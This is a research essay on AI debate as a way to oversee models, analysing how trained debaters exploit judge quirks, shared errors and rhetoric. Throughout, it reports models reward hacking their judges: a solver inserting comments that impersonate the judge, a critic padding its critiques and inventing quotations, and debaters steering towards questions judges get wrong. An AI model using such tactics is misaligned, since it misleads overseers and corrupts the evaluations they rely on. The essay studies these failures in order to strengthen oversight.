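Suppose one judge nearly always sides with whoever cites a court ruling, and every judge slightly prefers the longer speech. A debater normally wins half its debates. Citing a ruling raises that to 90% with the one judge and changes nothing with the others, while padding the speech raises it to 60% with everybody. If the debater always faces the judge who likes rulings, citing one is worth 40 percentage points and padding is worth 10. In a pool of ten equally common judges, the gains are:

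- Citing a ruling: 0.1 × 40 = 4 points
- Padding the speech: 1.0 × 10 = 10 points

Padding raises the debater's reward no more than before, but it is now the more effective trick, as it would be in any pool of more than four such judges. By Lyu and colleagues' measure, an error that only one judge accepts has a tenth of its original exposure in a pool of ten, while the exposure of a shared error is unchanged. The debater is therefore more likely to find the shared error first during training.

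The quirk also becomes harder to learn to exploit, because detecting a 4-point gain takes about 100 times as many debates as detecting a 40-point gain. If citing a ruling lowered the debater's win rate with each of the other nine judges by just 5 points, the net effect would be to lower its overall win rate by half a point.

A debater trained against a pool can still exploit each judge's quirks if it has room for all the tricks in one speech. Ten judges may have ten different quirks, but if each trick took a few words and didn't bother the other judges, the debater would be back at 90% with every judge. So a pool protects best against quirks when speeches are short or when a trick that pleases one judge annoys the others.

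### Why agreement among judges proves little

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, work out how much averaging over judges can help. In their simplest model, each judge's scoring error has a part that all the judges share and an independent part of its own. With *J* judges, the variance of the average error is

Var(shared part) + Var(own part)/*J*

Adding judges shrinks only the second term. A debater who faces one randomly drawn judge at a time gets the same average in the long run, so the formula also applies to a pool.

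If both parts have a variance of 1, the total is 2 with one judge, 1.1 with ten, and never less than 1. Afrin and Shihab also bound how far a model can inflate its score by writing *K* answers and keeping the one with the highest score. If extreme errors are rare, the bound grows with the square root of the product of the variance and log *K*. With these numbers, the bound is the same for the best of 1,000 answers scored by ten judges as for the best of about 45 scored by one. A longer search can therefore cancel the benefit of adding judges.

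Judges disagree only because of errors they don't share, so they can agree closely and all be wrong. Afrin and Shihab prove that no one can detect a shared error from the scores alone. If every judge overrates an answer by the same amount, the scores look exactly as they would if the answer were that much better. Detecting the error requires an outside check, such as a known correct answer. A stronger judge is a poor substitute, because its own mistakes look like errors that all the other judges share.

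The gain from extra judges can be tiny. *SLMJury* (2026) tested small language models at judging whether answers were correct. The top judges made mostly the same mistakes, and the best three-judge jury drawn from the top five was right 89.61% of the time, compared with 89.55% for the best single judge.

### Errors that fool judges outside the training

Training against one judge can teach a model to make errors that other judges also accept. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Zhou (2026) had Qwen3-4B, a small language model, answer grade-school maths problems and judge its own answers without seeing the correct ones. Training then made the model more likely to give the answers it had accepted. Zhou deliberately kept accuracy low by using an answer format that left little room for reasoning. After training, the judge accepted 94% of the answers, up from 72%, while accuracy stayed at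 about 20%.

Zhou then showed the answers to judges that were not used in training. The table gives the share of wrong answers that each judge accepted.

| Judge | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B (the training judge) | 65% | 91% |
| Qwen3-14B | 57% | 77% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 76% | 92% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 48% | 57% |
| Qwen3-4B, Gemma and Llama, if all three must accept | 44% | 55% |

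These figures come from the run in which the three-judge ensemble performed best. Across three runs, it accepted an average of 65% of wrong answers after training.

Part of what the model learned was probably specific to the Qwen family, since acceptance rose by 26 points with the training judge and only 9 with Llama. But the rest carried over to other judges. If one of the three judges in the ensemble had been picked at random each time, wrong answers would have passed 63% of the time before training and 80% after.

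The ensemble failed mainly because each judge was too lenient. Overlap between the judges' mistakes explains only a little of the failure. At the acceptance rates in the table, three judges who erred independently would all have accepted 47% of the wrong answers, compared with the actual 55%. The overlap was greater on programming problems, where three judges all accepted 16% of wrong programs, about 2.4 times as many as independent errors would produce.

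Zhou also tried training on the ensemble itself, so that an answer earned reward only if all three judges accepted it. The share of wrong answers accepted rose from 41% to 73% for the ensemble and from 56% to 85% for Qwen3-14B, a held-out judge. The calculation with the court ruling predicts this result. Once exploiting one judge's quirk no longer earns reward, training favors answers that fool all the judges, and those answers may well fool a new judge too.

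The experiment differs considerably from a debate with a randomly drawn judge. A unanimous panel gives no reward for fooling only one judge, so it pushes a model harder towards exploiting shared weaknesses than a random draw does. The held-out judge also came from the same family as the model, and nobody argued against the wrong answers.

The outcome also varied between runs. When Zhou repeated the original experiment with Gemma-3-12B as both model and judge, the model learned to fool its judge in three of five runs.

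A model that gets most answers right has less to gain from fooling the judge. When Zhou let Qwen3-4B reason at length, it was 84% accurate before training, and after training the judge's acceptance rate exceeded the model's true accuracy by only 9 points. Greater ability doesn't remove the need to fool the judge when debaters are assigned sides, because if one of the two answers is wrong, one debater still has to defend it.

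### Why answering first helped more than adding judges

Requiring the judge to write down its own answer before comparing it with the submitted one was much simpler than the ensemble and worked better. With this change, the judge accepted 1.2% of the wrong answers. Zhou had first told the judge to recompute the answer and reject the submitted one if unsure, but it still accepted 72%. The judge could see the submitted answer in both cases.

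A judge that starts from the submitted answer tends to rate how plausible it looks. A second and third judge do the same, so the most plausible wrong answers get past all of them. A judge that has already committed to its own answer accepts a wrong one only if it independently made the same mistake. Qwen3-4B solved 93% of these problems alone, so it should accept at most 7% of wrong answers. Reducing the share of wrong answers accepted from 72% to 1.2% by adding judges would take 14 judges with independent errors, each able to veto an answer.

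The remedy depends on whether the judge can answer the question. On the programming problems, Zhou had judges pick the best of 16 programs and measured how far their approval exceeded the programs' true success rate. When judges wrote their own solution first, this gap fell from 38 to 23 points for a judge with 8 billion parameters, but rose from 59 to 64 points for one with 1.7 billion, whose solutions were mostly wrong.

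Committing to a wrong answer does not protect a judge. Carro and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4 false beliefs about a topic and asked it to choose an answer before and after reading a debate. It was right 13% of the time before the debate and 8% after.

AI debate is meant for questions that judges can't answer unaided, and this remedy helps least with those questions. It could still help with smaller points inside a debate. For example, a judge who can't say whether a car ban would help the city can still work out how many people a bus lane carries before reading either side's figure.

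### Rhetoric and human judges

The 8.6-point effect of rhetoric that Liu and colleagues found in human judges pools four devices. Taken separately, they moved verdicts towards the side that used them by these amounts:

| Device | Shift in points | 95% confidence interval | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra length | 11.1 | −0.8 to 22.3 | 0.052 |
| Early framing | 9.2 | −2.4 to 20.4 | 0.105 |
| Needless jargon | 7.2 | −3.9 to 17.8 | 0.201 |
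| Logical fallacy | 7.1 | −3.9 to 18.0 | 0.201 |

Only the pooled effect was statistically significant (p = 0.002). Length came closest to significance on its own, but correcting for the four separate tests raises its p-value to 0.209. The experiment found no evidence that the devices differed in strength (p = 0.956), so it gives no reason to think length works and fallacies don't.

An average shift of 8.6 points could mean that the devices swayed nearly everyone slightly, or that they swayed a minority a lot. Each participant judged only one debate, so the data don't show which happened. A debater facing one random judge earns the same reward either way. On a large panel, however, the other judges could outvote a gullible minority, but voting wouldn't remove a tendency that everyone has.

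The effect is big enough to matter in a pool. A debater that wins half its debates can raise its win rate with any one judge by at most 50 points, so in a pool of ten equally common judges, exploiting a single judge's quirk can add at most 5 points overall. A device that adds 8.6 points on average therefore helps more than any such quirk.

Speaking order seemed to matter even more. Participants were right 63% of the time when the side with the true culprit spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. But there were only four stories, and each kept the same speaking order, so some of this difference may come from the stories. In any case, a debater can exploit the order only if it can choose when to speak.

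### Training with an opponent

In Zhou's experiments, nobody had a reason to point out the errors. Kenton and colleagues tested the effect of giving a model that reason. They trained a model comparable to Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash on difficult competition-style maths problems. In the single-player version, the model wrote a solution, and a weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, judged whether the final answer was correct. In the debate version, the same model also played a critic, which read the solution and argued against it before the judge decided. The solver's reward was its share of the judge's eight votes, and the critic's was the remaining share.

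The experiment used only one judge model, so it shows the effect of adding an opponent but doesn't test the effect of a varied pool. It also differs from a debate in which each side is assigned an answer to defend, because the critic had none.

On problems held back from training, accuracy peaked at 72.6% for the single player and 74.7% for the debate version. Training on the correct answers reached 77.3%, so debate closed about 45% of the gap between the single player and that result.

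The difference after the peak was more important. The single player kept earning more reward while its accuracy fell. It learned to insert comments that impersonated the judge or a critic, and by 30% of the way through training it did so about 90% of the time. The judge's written assessments shrank from 3,000 words to 500. With a critic, the solver didn't develop these habits, and its accuracy stayed near the peak. Staying near the peak matters most on tasks with no answer key, because nobody can tell when accuracy has peaked and training should stop.

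Kenton and colleagues also played solvers and critics from different stages of training against each other. Neither improved noticeably after about the first 40% of training, and there was no clear sign that they were cycling through the same strategies.

However, the critic hacked the judge too. In early runs without a word limit, its critiques grew much longer and it won on almost every problem. Kenton and colleagues report that the solver's accuracy collapsed. They fixed this by limiting critiques to 50, 100 or 150 words, with a penalty for going over. At 150 words, the critic used more bold type and emphatic language and sometimes dominated, but the solver's accuracy held.

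A varied pool might have made the impersonation less effective if some judges had ignored it. It probably wouldn't have stopped the critic's padding, since earlier research has found that both people and AI judges tend to favour longer answers. The word limit worked because it prevented padding regardless of who was judging, but a critic may need more than 150 words to explain a subtle mistake. This kind of fix also requires someone to notice the weakness and write a rule against it, which is easy for length and much harder for bad reasoning.

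Kenton and colleagues suspect that strong enough training against any fixed source of reward, however intelligent, will find its flaws unless something in the training prevents it. A pool whose make-up never changes is also a fixed source of reward.

### Steering the debate towards the judges' mistakes

Debaters can also influence which question the judge answers. In recursive debate, they break a hard question into smaller ones until they reach one that the judge can settle. A dishonest debater earns reward by reaching a question that judges get wrong.

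Voudouris, Witte and Akata (2026) examine this danger in *Judge hacking in recursive debate protocols*. According to Carro and colleagues' summary, they argue that systematic judge errors could let dishonest debaters win, and that diverse juries might reduce the risk, but a majority vote wouldn't remove biases that the jurors share. They also argue that a jury's accuracy on typical claims matters less than its accuracy on the worst claims a debater could steer it towards. Carro and colleagues' own panels don't test this, because their debaters argued for fixed statements.

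The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has proposed a debate rule that tolerates some judge errors even if nobody knows which answers are wrong. The rule assumes that judges get at most a small fraction ε of questions wrong. One debater argues that a statement is true, and a challenger tries to refute it. The challenger may mark up to a fraction ε of the questions that could come up. When the debate reaches a marked question, the challenger can replace the judge's answer with any other. If both sides play perfectly, the first debater wins only with an argument that would survive errors on any fraction ε of the questions.

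A list of marked questions would be too long to write out, so the proposal uses a frozen copy of the challenger instead. Anyone can ask the copy whether it would mark a given question, and test it on a sample to check that it doesn't mark too many. The copy would have to work out much of its strategy before the debate begins, which could be very difficult.

The rule could also be too strict. If the challenger marks questions after hearing the statement, it may be able to mark every question relevant to that statement, since these could be a tiny fraction of all possible questions. Even an honest debater could then hardly win.

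Choosing ε is also difficult, because many questions have no answer key against which to measure judges' errors. One could raise ε until debates stopped producing useful results and then lower it slightly, but this would set the tolerance by usefulness rather than safety.

The most serious problem is deciding which questions to count when measuring how often judges err. Suppose judges are wrong on 1% of the questions people ordinarily ask them. Training rewards a dishonest debater for steering debates to that 1%, and if it succeeds in 40% of debates, the judges are wrong in 40% of debates. The successful lies in Irving and colleagues' digit experiment similarly clustered on 8 and 9. Researchers could instead count errors among the questions that trained debaters reach, which the debates reveal. But the steering casts doubt on the assumption that judges rarely err on those questions.

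A varied pool helps if its judges are wrong about different questions. Suppose a pool has three judges, each equally likely to be drawn and each wrong on 1% of questions. If their errors don't overlap, a dishonest debater that reaches one of these questions fools a randomly drawn judge a third of the time and never fools a majority of the three. If the judges are all wrong on the same questions, the debater fools all three.

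### When an opponent can expose a shared weakness

An honest opponent could tell any judge about the trick. This should work best against leniency, because an opponent with an incentive to attack every answer gives the judge reasons to reject wrong ones. Leniency seems to be common among capable AI judges. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) compared 20 combinations of models and debate formats. In 14 of them, at least 70% of the judges' errors came from accepting a wrong answer instead of rejecting a right one.

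The opponent has to find the mistake before it can explain it. Kenton and colleagues note that debate without training helped in these experiments only when the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. The judge has to be reasonably capable too. In *When does debate help a weak judge?*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) found that debate beat a single advocate only when the judge's ability was above a certain level.

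Some flaws in arguments are hard for anyone to find. AISI's *Cognitive Science*, a research agenda on human supervision, points to earlier experiments in which human debaters could win with ambiguous language or with arguments whose flaws were hard to locate. In such cases, an opponent may be sure that an argument is wrong but unable to show the judge a specific flaw.

Even an opponent who knows the truth may struggle to convince the judge of it. Kenton and colleagues trained a critic on correct answers in two ways. It learned to classify solutions accurately as right or wrong, but it improved only slowly when trained to convince the judge of the correct verdict, perhaps because the judge was hard to sway or inconsistent.

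Judges also have to tell true accusations from false ones. When Kenton and colleagues weakened the judge by removing its hidden reasoning and limiting its replies to fewer than fifty words, the critic often invented quotations from the solution. The judge could have checked these against the text in front of it, but the critic swayed it easily. Letting the solver reply brought accuracy close to what debate had achieved with the stronger judge, but the solver also used bold type, capital letters and accusations against the critic.

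Results from Liu and colleagues hint that pointing out a rhetorical device could reduce its effect on human judges. The 30% of participants who correctly identified the side using a device chose that side 48% of the time, compared with 63% for the others (p = 0.014). But they identified the side after giving their verdict, so some may have called a side biased because they had already rejected it. The researchers also left the other side's speeches unchanged when they added a device, so the 8.6-point shift is the effect of a device that nobody pointed out during the debate.

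An accusation is most likely to succeed when judges can check it without relying on the ability they are weak in. A judge who overrates long speeches can still see that one speech is twice as long as the other and repeats itself. A judge impressed by jargon can see that "vehicular exclusion" just means "banning cars". But a judge who misses a logical fallacy may also fail to follow the explanation of why it is one, and may find a confident denial just as convincing.

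Directing judges to evidence might work better than describing the trick. Among participants in Liu and colleagues' experiment who explained their verdicts, those who focused on physical evidence were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for the rest. The participants who focused on evidence may have been more careful readers, so pointing other judges to it might not help as much.

*quantilized debate and consultancy in image environments 2* revisited the kind of image experiment that Irving and colleagues had run. As the debaters became more capable, a single advocate led a fixed judge to more wrong verdicts, while accuracy under debate stayed level. But debate barely beat combining the same judge's verdicts on random parts of the image, so the opponent seemed mainly to limit judge hacking, without explaining anything very well.

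In training, a debater will learn to expose its opponent's trick only if that wins more debates than copying it. Suppose padding raises one debater's win rate from 50% to 60%. The other can pad its own speeches and get back to 50%. If it complains about the padding instead, and half the judges then ignore the extra length, it gets back only to 45%. Complaining works better than copying only if judges penalise the padding rather than just ignore it. Otherwise both debaters learn to pad, and the padding doesn't show up in their win rates because each still wins half its debates.

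## How much is lost by not tailoring, and are general arguments better ones?

A debater that doesn't know the judge can't tailor its appeals. In the invented pool with two types of judge, knowing the type would have raised the debater's win rate from 65% to 80%. Real judges may differ much less in what persuades them. If so, a debater would use much the same arguments whether or not it knew the judge.

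The best measurements come from political research on microtargeting, or using data about a person to choose which message they see.

### What targeting adds

In 2023, Tappin, Wittenberg and colleagues published a test of something close to the debater's problem. According to MIT News' *Study: Microtargeting works, just not the way people think*, they gave more than 23,000 people either a video advert or only basic information about a policy. The policies were a US citizenship bill and a universal basic income. They used the reactions to find the advert that worked best overall and to train a model to predict the best advert for each person. They then tested both ways of choosing an advert on over 5,000 new people.

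Choosing adverts by a single viewer's trait, such as party, could be 70% more effective than showing everyone the best overall advert. Using more traits, up to four, brought no further gain. The benefit varied a lot between the two policies and was smaller in a second experiment on a less common kind of campaign.

The best overall advert corresponds to the argument with the highest W(a), so a debater facing a random judge could lose roughly this 70% gain by not tailoring its argument. But the gain is small in absolute terms when the original effect is small. If the best overall advert moved support by 3 percentage points, the targeted one would move it by about 5.

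In *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models*, Hackenburg and Margetts (2024) had GPT-4 write a new message for each reader instead of choosing from a fixed set. Most of their 8,587 American participants read about 200 words in favour of one of four policy positions. GPT-4 received between one and nine true facts about some readers, such as their age, religion and party, and false facts or none about others. The table shows how many percentage points each kind of message added to support, compared with reading nothing.

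| Issue | Correct facts | False facts | No facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digital privacy | 8.02 | 8.03 | 6.37 |
| Sanctions on China | 7.29 | 4.21 | 11.94 |
| Support for NATO | 5.62 | 0.96 | 8.37 |
| Renewable energy | 0.41 | 0.14 | 1.07 |
| Weighted average | 4.83 | 3.12 | 6.20 |

On average, the difference between giving GPT-4 correct facts about the reader and giving it none could easily be due to chance (p = 0.226). But on China and NATO, the messages it wrote without any facts did significantly better. Nine facts helped no more than one. One explanation Hackenburg and Margetts offer is that GPT-4 may have relied on stereotypes about what each group thinks. In their *Reply to Teeny and Matz* (2024), they agree with critics that these results don't show that personalisation can't work.

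*On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) tested targeting in short debates with 900 people. Each participant debated either another person or GPT-4, and some opponents could see personal data about the participant. An earlier version, *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of Large Language Models* (2024), lists this data as gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment and political affiliation. Participants rated their agreement with a proposition before and after the debate, so in effect they judged a debate they had taken part in.

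When GPT-4 with personal data and a human opponent weren't equally persuasive, GPT-4 did better 64.4% of the time. That comparison changes both the debater and the data, so it doesn't isolate the value of the data. The paper first reported that GPT-4 was also significantly more persuasive with the data than without it. But an *Author Correction* (2026) puts the increase in the odds of greater agreement at 48.7%, with a 95% confidence interval from −2.9% to 127.6% (p = 0.07). Converted in the same way as the 64.4%, these odds mean that GPT-4 with the data did better than GPT-4 without it about 60% of the time, with a 95% confidence interval from 49% to 69%.

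The largest study found a small but clear gain from personalisation. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), 19 language models discussed 707 political issues with 76,977 adults in the UK. Some models received the person's starting opinion and the reasons for it. The researchers trained others on personal data, or used a personalised reward model to choose between possible replies. Personalisation added an average of 0.43 percentage points to the change in opinion (95% confidence interval 0.22 to 0.64), and no method added more than 1 point.

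Telling the model to use facts and evidence added much more, 2.29 points over a plain instruction to be persuasive. Telling it to reframe the argument around moral values made it less persuasive than the plain instruction did.

*Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* also found no clear advantage for targeted messages over a single generic one. Two papers on targeting by psychological traits were more favourable to it. *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale* (Matz, Teeny and colleagues, 2024) found that personalised messages from ChatGPT influenced people more than other messages, across seven small studies with 1,788 participants in total. *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting* estimates that matching an advert's style to readers' personalities would persuade about 2,490 more people per 100,000.

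### Why the gains vary

Part of the disagreement comes from what researchers compare targeted messages with. *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting* compares adverts that match a reader's personality with adverts that match it less well. In Hackenburg and Margetts' experiment, messages tailored with correct facts about the reader also appeared more persuasive than messages tailored with false ones (4.83 points against 3.12, though this difference isn't significant), but not more persuasive than messages that used no such facts. Experiments with mismatched messages therefore exaggerate what a debater loses by not knowing the judge, because it would use its best general argument instead of a mismatched one.

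Persuaders also differ in how they learn what each person likes. GPT-4 had to guess, whereas Tappin and colleagues' model learned from thousands of measured reactions. A debater in training also learns from reactions, so it might gain more than GPT-4 did from knowing the judge. But the personalised reward model of Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) learned from real conversations too, and still added less than a point. One possible reason is that people's replies revealed a lot about their views, so even a model without personal data could adapt. A silent judge gives a debater no such replies, so 0.43 points may understate what the debater loses by not tailoring.

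Targeting can only help when different people find different arguments convincing, and on some issues one argument may be the best for nearly everybody. On others, support may already be so high that no argument can add much. In Hackenburg and Margetts' experiment, for example, support for renewable energy was already very high, and no message raised it much.

Facts such as age and party are also imperfect clues to a judge's type. In the pool with A and B judges, suppose the debater has a clue that is right with probability *q*, and that an appeal to B judges works as well on them as the majority appeal does on A judges. The debater wins 80% of debates when the clue is right and 30% when it's wrong, which is 30% + 50% × *q* overall. That beats the general argument's 65% only if the clue is right more than 70% of the time. Wrong guesses can hurt real persuaders too. In Hackenburg and Margetts'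 experiment, messages based on false facts about the reader were only half as persuasive as messages based on no facts about the reader (p = 0.016).

A debater who knew exactly how a judge responds to arguments could gain much more than these studies suggest, particularly if the judge had a strong quirk, like the judge who sided with anyone citing a court ruling. Hiding the judge's identity therefore probably changes little when the debater would otherwise know only a few traits of an ordinary person. It could matter much more when the judges are AI models with quirks that a debater can learn.

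### Do people who disagree move together?

Targeting may add so little because most people respond to a message in much the same way. The political scientist Alexander Coppock calls this persuasion in parallel. When people with opposing views receive the same information, they tend to move in the same direction by similar amounts, so they end up about as far apart as they began. Hackenburg and Margetts cite several studies by Coppock and colleagues, including one of 59 experiments on political adverts, as evidence that groups rarely react differently. Jacobs-Harukawa (2021), in *Does Microtargeting Work?*, also describes the effects of political adverts as small and uniform, and contrasts this with claims that microtargeting can swing elections.

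Recent experiments with AI are mostly consistent with this. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI models with human persuaders, including champion debaters. On political issues, the AI was significantly more persuasive in 45 of 49 subgroups. Among people who initially opposed the position being argued, 48% supported it after talking with the AI, compared with 24% to 34% for the different groups of human persuaders. Human persuaders who said they relied more on stories, the listener's values or open questions than on facts were no more persuasive than the others.

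But people can all move in the same direction and still react differently enough for targeting to help. Suppose one advert moves Democrats by 5 points and Republicans by 1, a second does the reverse, and the groups are the same size. Either advert shown to everyone moves people by 3 points on average. Showing each group the advert that suits it better moves both by 5 points, which is 67% more and close to the gain Tappin and colleagues found. Neither group moves backwards, so a study that measured only the direction of change would find persuasion in parallel.

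Matz and colleagues' results are harder to reconcile with the idea that people react to messages in much the same way. They matched messages to people's psychological profiles, so studies that compare groups by age, party or education could miss the differences they found.

Even if an argument shifted every judge's opinion by the same amount, the debater would still earn most of its extra reward from nearly undecided judges, because their verdicts would be the most likely to change.

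### AI debaters and unfamiliar judges

*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes et al., 2024) provides the best-known evidence that persuasive debaters can help judges they weren't selected to please. Two debaters read a science-fiction story and argued for different answers to a question about it. The judge couldn't read the story, but an automatic check marked the quotations that matched the text. The researchers made the debaters more persuasive without training them. The debaters wrote up to 16 versions of each argument, and a language model picked the one that a judge would probably find most convincing.

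Model judges became more accurate as the debaters became more persuasive, even when a different model had picked the arguments. With a single adviser instead of two debaters, selecting for persuasiveness made the judges less accurate.

Human judges, whose preferences played no part in the selection, were right 88% of the time after a debate, 78% after hearing a single adviser, and 60% with no help. Letting them question the debaters didn't raise their accuracy, although questions can show a debater what a judge cares about.

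These results show that arguments chosen to score well with one model can also help other judges. But picking the best of 16 arguments optimizes them much less than training does, and the human experiments compared debate with other arrangements, not strong debaters with weak ones. The quotations probably also mattered a great deal. Khan and colleagues warn that without them, a debater could invent a version of the story that makes its answer correct.

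Reedi and colleagues evolved debate prompts on the same kind of task, so they varied the debaters instead of the judges. In one version, prompts survived by winning debates, and in the other by helping the judge find the right answer. In most conditions, accuracy fell less on new questions when prompts were selected for winning, by up to 13.94%.

The judge didn't change, so the experiment tests whether strategies carry over to new questions, not to new judges. In one run, prompts that won more often also led to more accurate verdicts, with a correlation of 0.89. The researchers deliberately kept one family of prompts bad, and including it probably raises the correlation above what it would be among serious strategies alone.

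Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, chose judges who disagreed about COVID-19, 34 with mainstream views and 34 sceptics, and asked them whether specific claims about the disease were true. The judges heard either two GPT-4o debaters or a single GPT-4o adviser that argued for the right answer about half the time.

| | Before debate | After debate | Before adviser | After adviser |
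|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mainstream judges | 64.2% | 71.1% | 63.4% | 55.9% |
| Sceptical judges | 62.0% | 69.0% | 59.3% | 64.3% |

Debate raised the accuracy of both mainstream and sceptical judges by about 7 points. Mainstream judges were 15.2 points more accurate with debate than with a single adviser. Sceptics were 4.7 points more accurate, but that difference isn't statistically significant (p = 0.2). Debate's advantage over the adviser is larger for mainstream judges mainly because the adviser misled them more often.

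When the adviser argued against a judge's first answer, mainstream judges switched to its side about 66% of the time and sceptics about 52% (calculated from the paper's results). Both groups moved in the same direction, as Coppock's work would predict, but sceptics moved less.

The debaters relied mostly on conflicting evidence, which appeared in 67% of cases with either group of judges, and they rarely used stories or tried to build rapport. This pattern mainly shows how GPT-4o argues by default, not that the debaters had found one approach to be best for both groups. They hadn't been trained to win, and they could only have learned what the human judges believed from the judges' questions.

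Rahman and colleagues also had GPT-4o act as the judge, using the human judges' beliefs and demographic details. It was right 78.5% of the time when the debaters knew these details and 77.3% when they didn't. However, accuracy can stay the same even when debaters tailor their arguments, because the effects cancel out if both do it equally well.

### Does wide appeal mean that an argument is sound?

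An argument can persuade every type of judge because it is right, or because the judges all share a weakness. Here are two arguments for the car ban that might work on nearly everyone:

- "The city's own traffic count shows that six in ten cars in the centre drive through without stopping, so most of this traffic has no need to be there."
- "You don't need a traffic study to see that the ban will work. Anyone with common sense can tell."

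Any judge can look up the traffic count, and the opponent can quote it if the figure is four in ten, but the appeal to common sense contains nothing to check. It flatters judges' confidence in their own judgement, which judges of every type probably have, and an opponent of the ban could make the same appeal by changing "work" to "fail".

People don't seem good at telling sound claims from unsound ones in conversation. Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) found that the number of checkable claims explained 89% of the variation in persuasiveness between groups of persuaders, while the number of accurate claims explained 75%. The share of a persuader's claims that were false barely correlated (0.05) with whether listeners felt that the persuader had lied or made things up.

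It isn't clear why more claims are more persuasive. Each claim may add a little to the case. A longer list is also more likely to include something that appeals to a particular listener, which would make it a hedged appeal. Or people may take a long list as a sign of a strong case, which would be a weakness that listeners share.

Selecting for persuasiveness can reduce accuracy. Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model on 56,283 conversations with people who held a wide range of views, then used it to choose the most persuasive reply at each turn. With open models, this raised persuasiveness by 2.32 points and lowered the share of accurate claims by 2.22 points. Telling a model to fabricate information didn't make it significantly more persuasive, so the false claims were probably a side effect of making more claims.

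Wide appeal is still some evidence that an argument is sound, but training weakens that evidence. In an invented example, half of all arguments are sound, and before training, 30% of the sound arguments and 5% of the unsound ones persuade every type of judge. An argument that persuades everyone is then 86% likely to be sound (30 out of 35). Suppose training teaches debaters with the wrong answer to appeal to everyone, so that 25% of unsound arguments now persuade every type of judge. An argument that persuades everyone is then only 55% likely to be sound (30 out of 55).

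An opponent can restore most of the difference if judges can check its rebuttals. If rebuttals defeat 80% of the unsound arguments and 10% of the sound ones, 27 sound arguments survive for every 5 unsound ones. An argument that still persuades everyone is then 84% likely to be sound, up from 55%. If judges can't tell a good rebuttal from a bad one, rebuttals might defeat half of each kind, and the likelihood would stay at 55%.

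Khan and colleagues' results fit this account, since the same kind of selection raised accuracy with an opponent and lowered it without one. Their judges also had verified quotations. An opponent alone isn't enough, because rhetorical devices swayed people in Liu and colleagues' experiment even though they read both sides.

The opponent also needs enough room to reply, because a debater with no word limit could make more claims than anyone could answer. In Hackenburg and colleagues' (2026) experiments, an unrestricted AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers limited it to human writing speeds and message lengths, it made about 12 and was no more persuasive than champion debaters who had practised against the unrestricted version. It still made roughly one claim for every 30 words. At that rate, a 150-word speech would contain about five claims, and an opponent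 with 150 words could use about 30 words to answer each.

### When agreement is the only test

No judge can look up whether cleaner air is worth a longer walk for some people. On questions of value like this, agreement among people with different priorities may be the only test, so wide appeal counts for more than on questions of fact. If a judge who cares most about trade, one who cares most about health and one who cares most about access all accept an argument after hearing the best case against it, it has at least survived the objections each of them would raise.

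Such agreement depends heavily on who is in the pool. If all the judges live in the city, they may accept an argument that ignores commuters. Judges can also agree with the same words but interpret them differently, such as the promise to keep the centre "open to everyone who needs it". Asking each judge to explain what the city should do would reveal this false agreement.

Agreement straight after a debate may not last either. When Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) contacted participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect on their opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. If judges would give a different verdict a few months later, their first verdict is weak evidence of what they value. Trainers could ask the judges again after a delay and reward only agreement that lasted, but training would then be very slow.

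Most disputes about values also contain questions of fact. Debaters can give evidence about how much longer the walk would be, and for how many people, and judges can check it. Once the facts are settled, judges may still disagree about how to weigh them. In that case there may be no general argument to find, and a debater that wins with every type of judge may have hidden the trade-off.

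## How does the make-up of the pool change the outcome?

A debater does best with a majority appeal when the minority is small or when the appeal works almost as well on the minority as on the majority. In the 60/40 example, the majority appeal won 80% of debates with A judges and 30% with B judges. If *m* is the minority's share of the pool and *d* is the gap between the two win rates, the majority appeal's overall win rate is 0.80 − *m* × *d*. The general argument's win rate is 0.65, so the majority appeal does better whenever *m* × *d* is below 0.15. In the example, *m* × *d* is 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.20, so the general argument wins more often.

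The gap is largest, at 0.80, when B judges never accept the majority appeal. Even then, the general argument is the better choice only if B judges make up more than about 19% of the pool (0.15/0.80). Adding a few unusual judges to an otherwise uniform pool therefore probably won't change what debaters learn.

The same pool can push the two debaters towards different strategies. A debater defending a wrong answer may have no good general argument, so it must choose between the hedged argument and the majority appeal. The hedged argument wins at a rate of 0.62, and with 67% A judges the majority appeal wins at a rate of 0.635. This debater would therefore appeal to the A judges, while an opponent with a good general argument would still use it.

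How much the types of judge differ also affects whether a good general argument exists. A debater is more likely to find one when judges differ only in how much evidence they want than when they draw opposite conclusions from the same fact, as the owners and renters do.

### When judges make the same mistakes

The classic case for using several judges is Condorcet's jury theorem, from 1785. Suppose judges choose between two answers, vote independently, and are each right more than half of the time. A majority vote is then right more often than one judge, and its accuracy approaches 100% as the panel grows. If three judges are each right 70% of the time, their majority is right 0.7³ + 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 78.4% of the time. With nine such judges, the majority is right about 90% of the time.

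By Condorcet's jury theorem, a majority vote is less accurate than a single judge when judges are usually wrong. If three judges are each right 40% of the time and err independently, their majority is right only 35.2% of the time. Trained debaters look for arguments that judges assess badly, so a vote can increase the errors those arguments cause.

Correlated errors reduce the benefit of voting. Suppose the three judges who are right 70% of the time all give the same verdict on 39% of questions, for some shared reason, and vote independently on the rest. Their majority is right 0.39 × 70% + 0.61 × 78.4% = 75.1% of the time. Adding more judges of this kind can't raise the majority's accuracy above 88.3%.

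Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured a correlation of 0.39 among nine AI models from seven families. Each model read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decided whether the second followed from the first, contradicted it, or did neither. The correct label was the one most of 100 people had chosen. By the formula for correlated votes given earlier, the nine votes were worth 2.18 independent ones.

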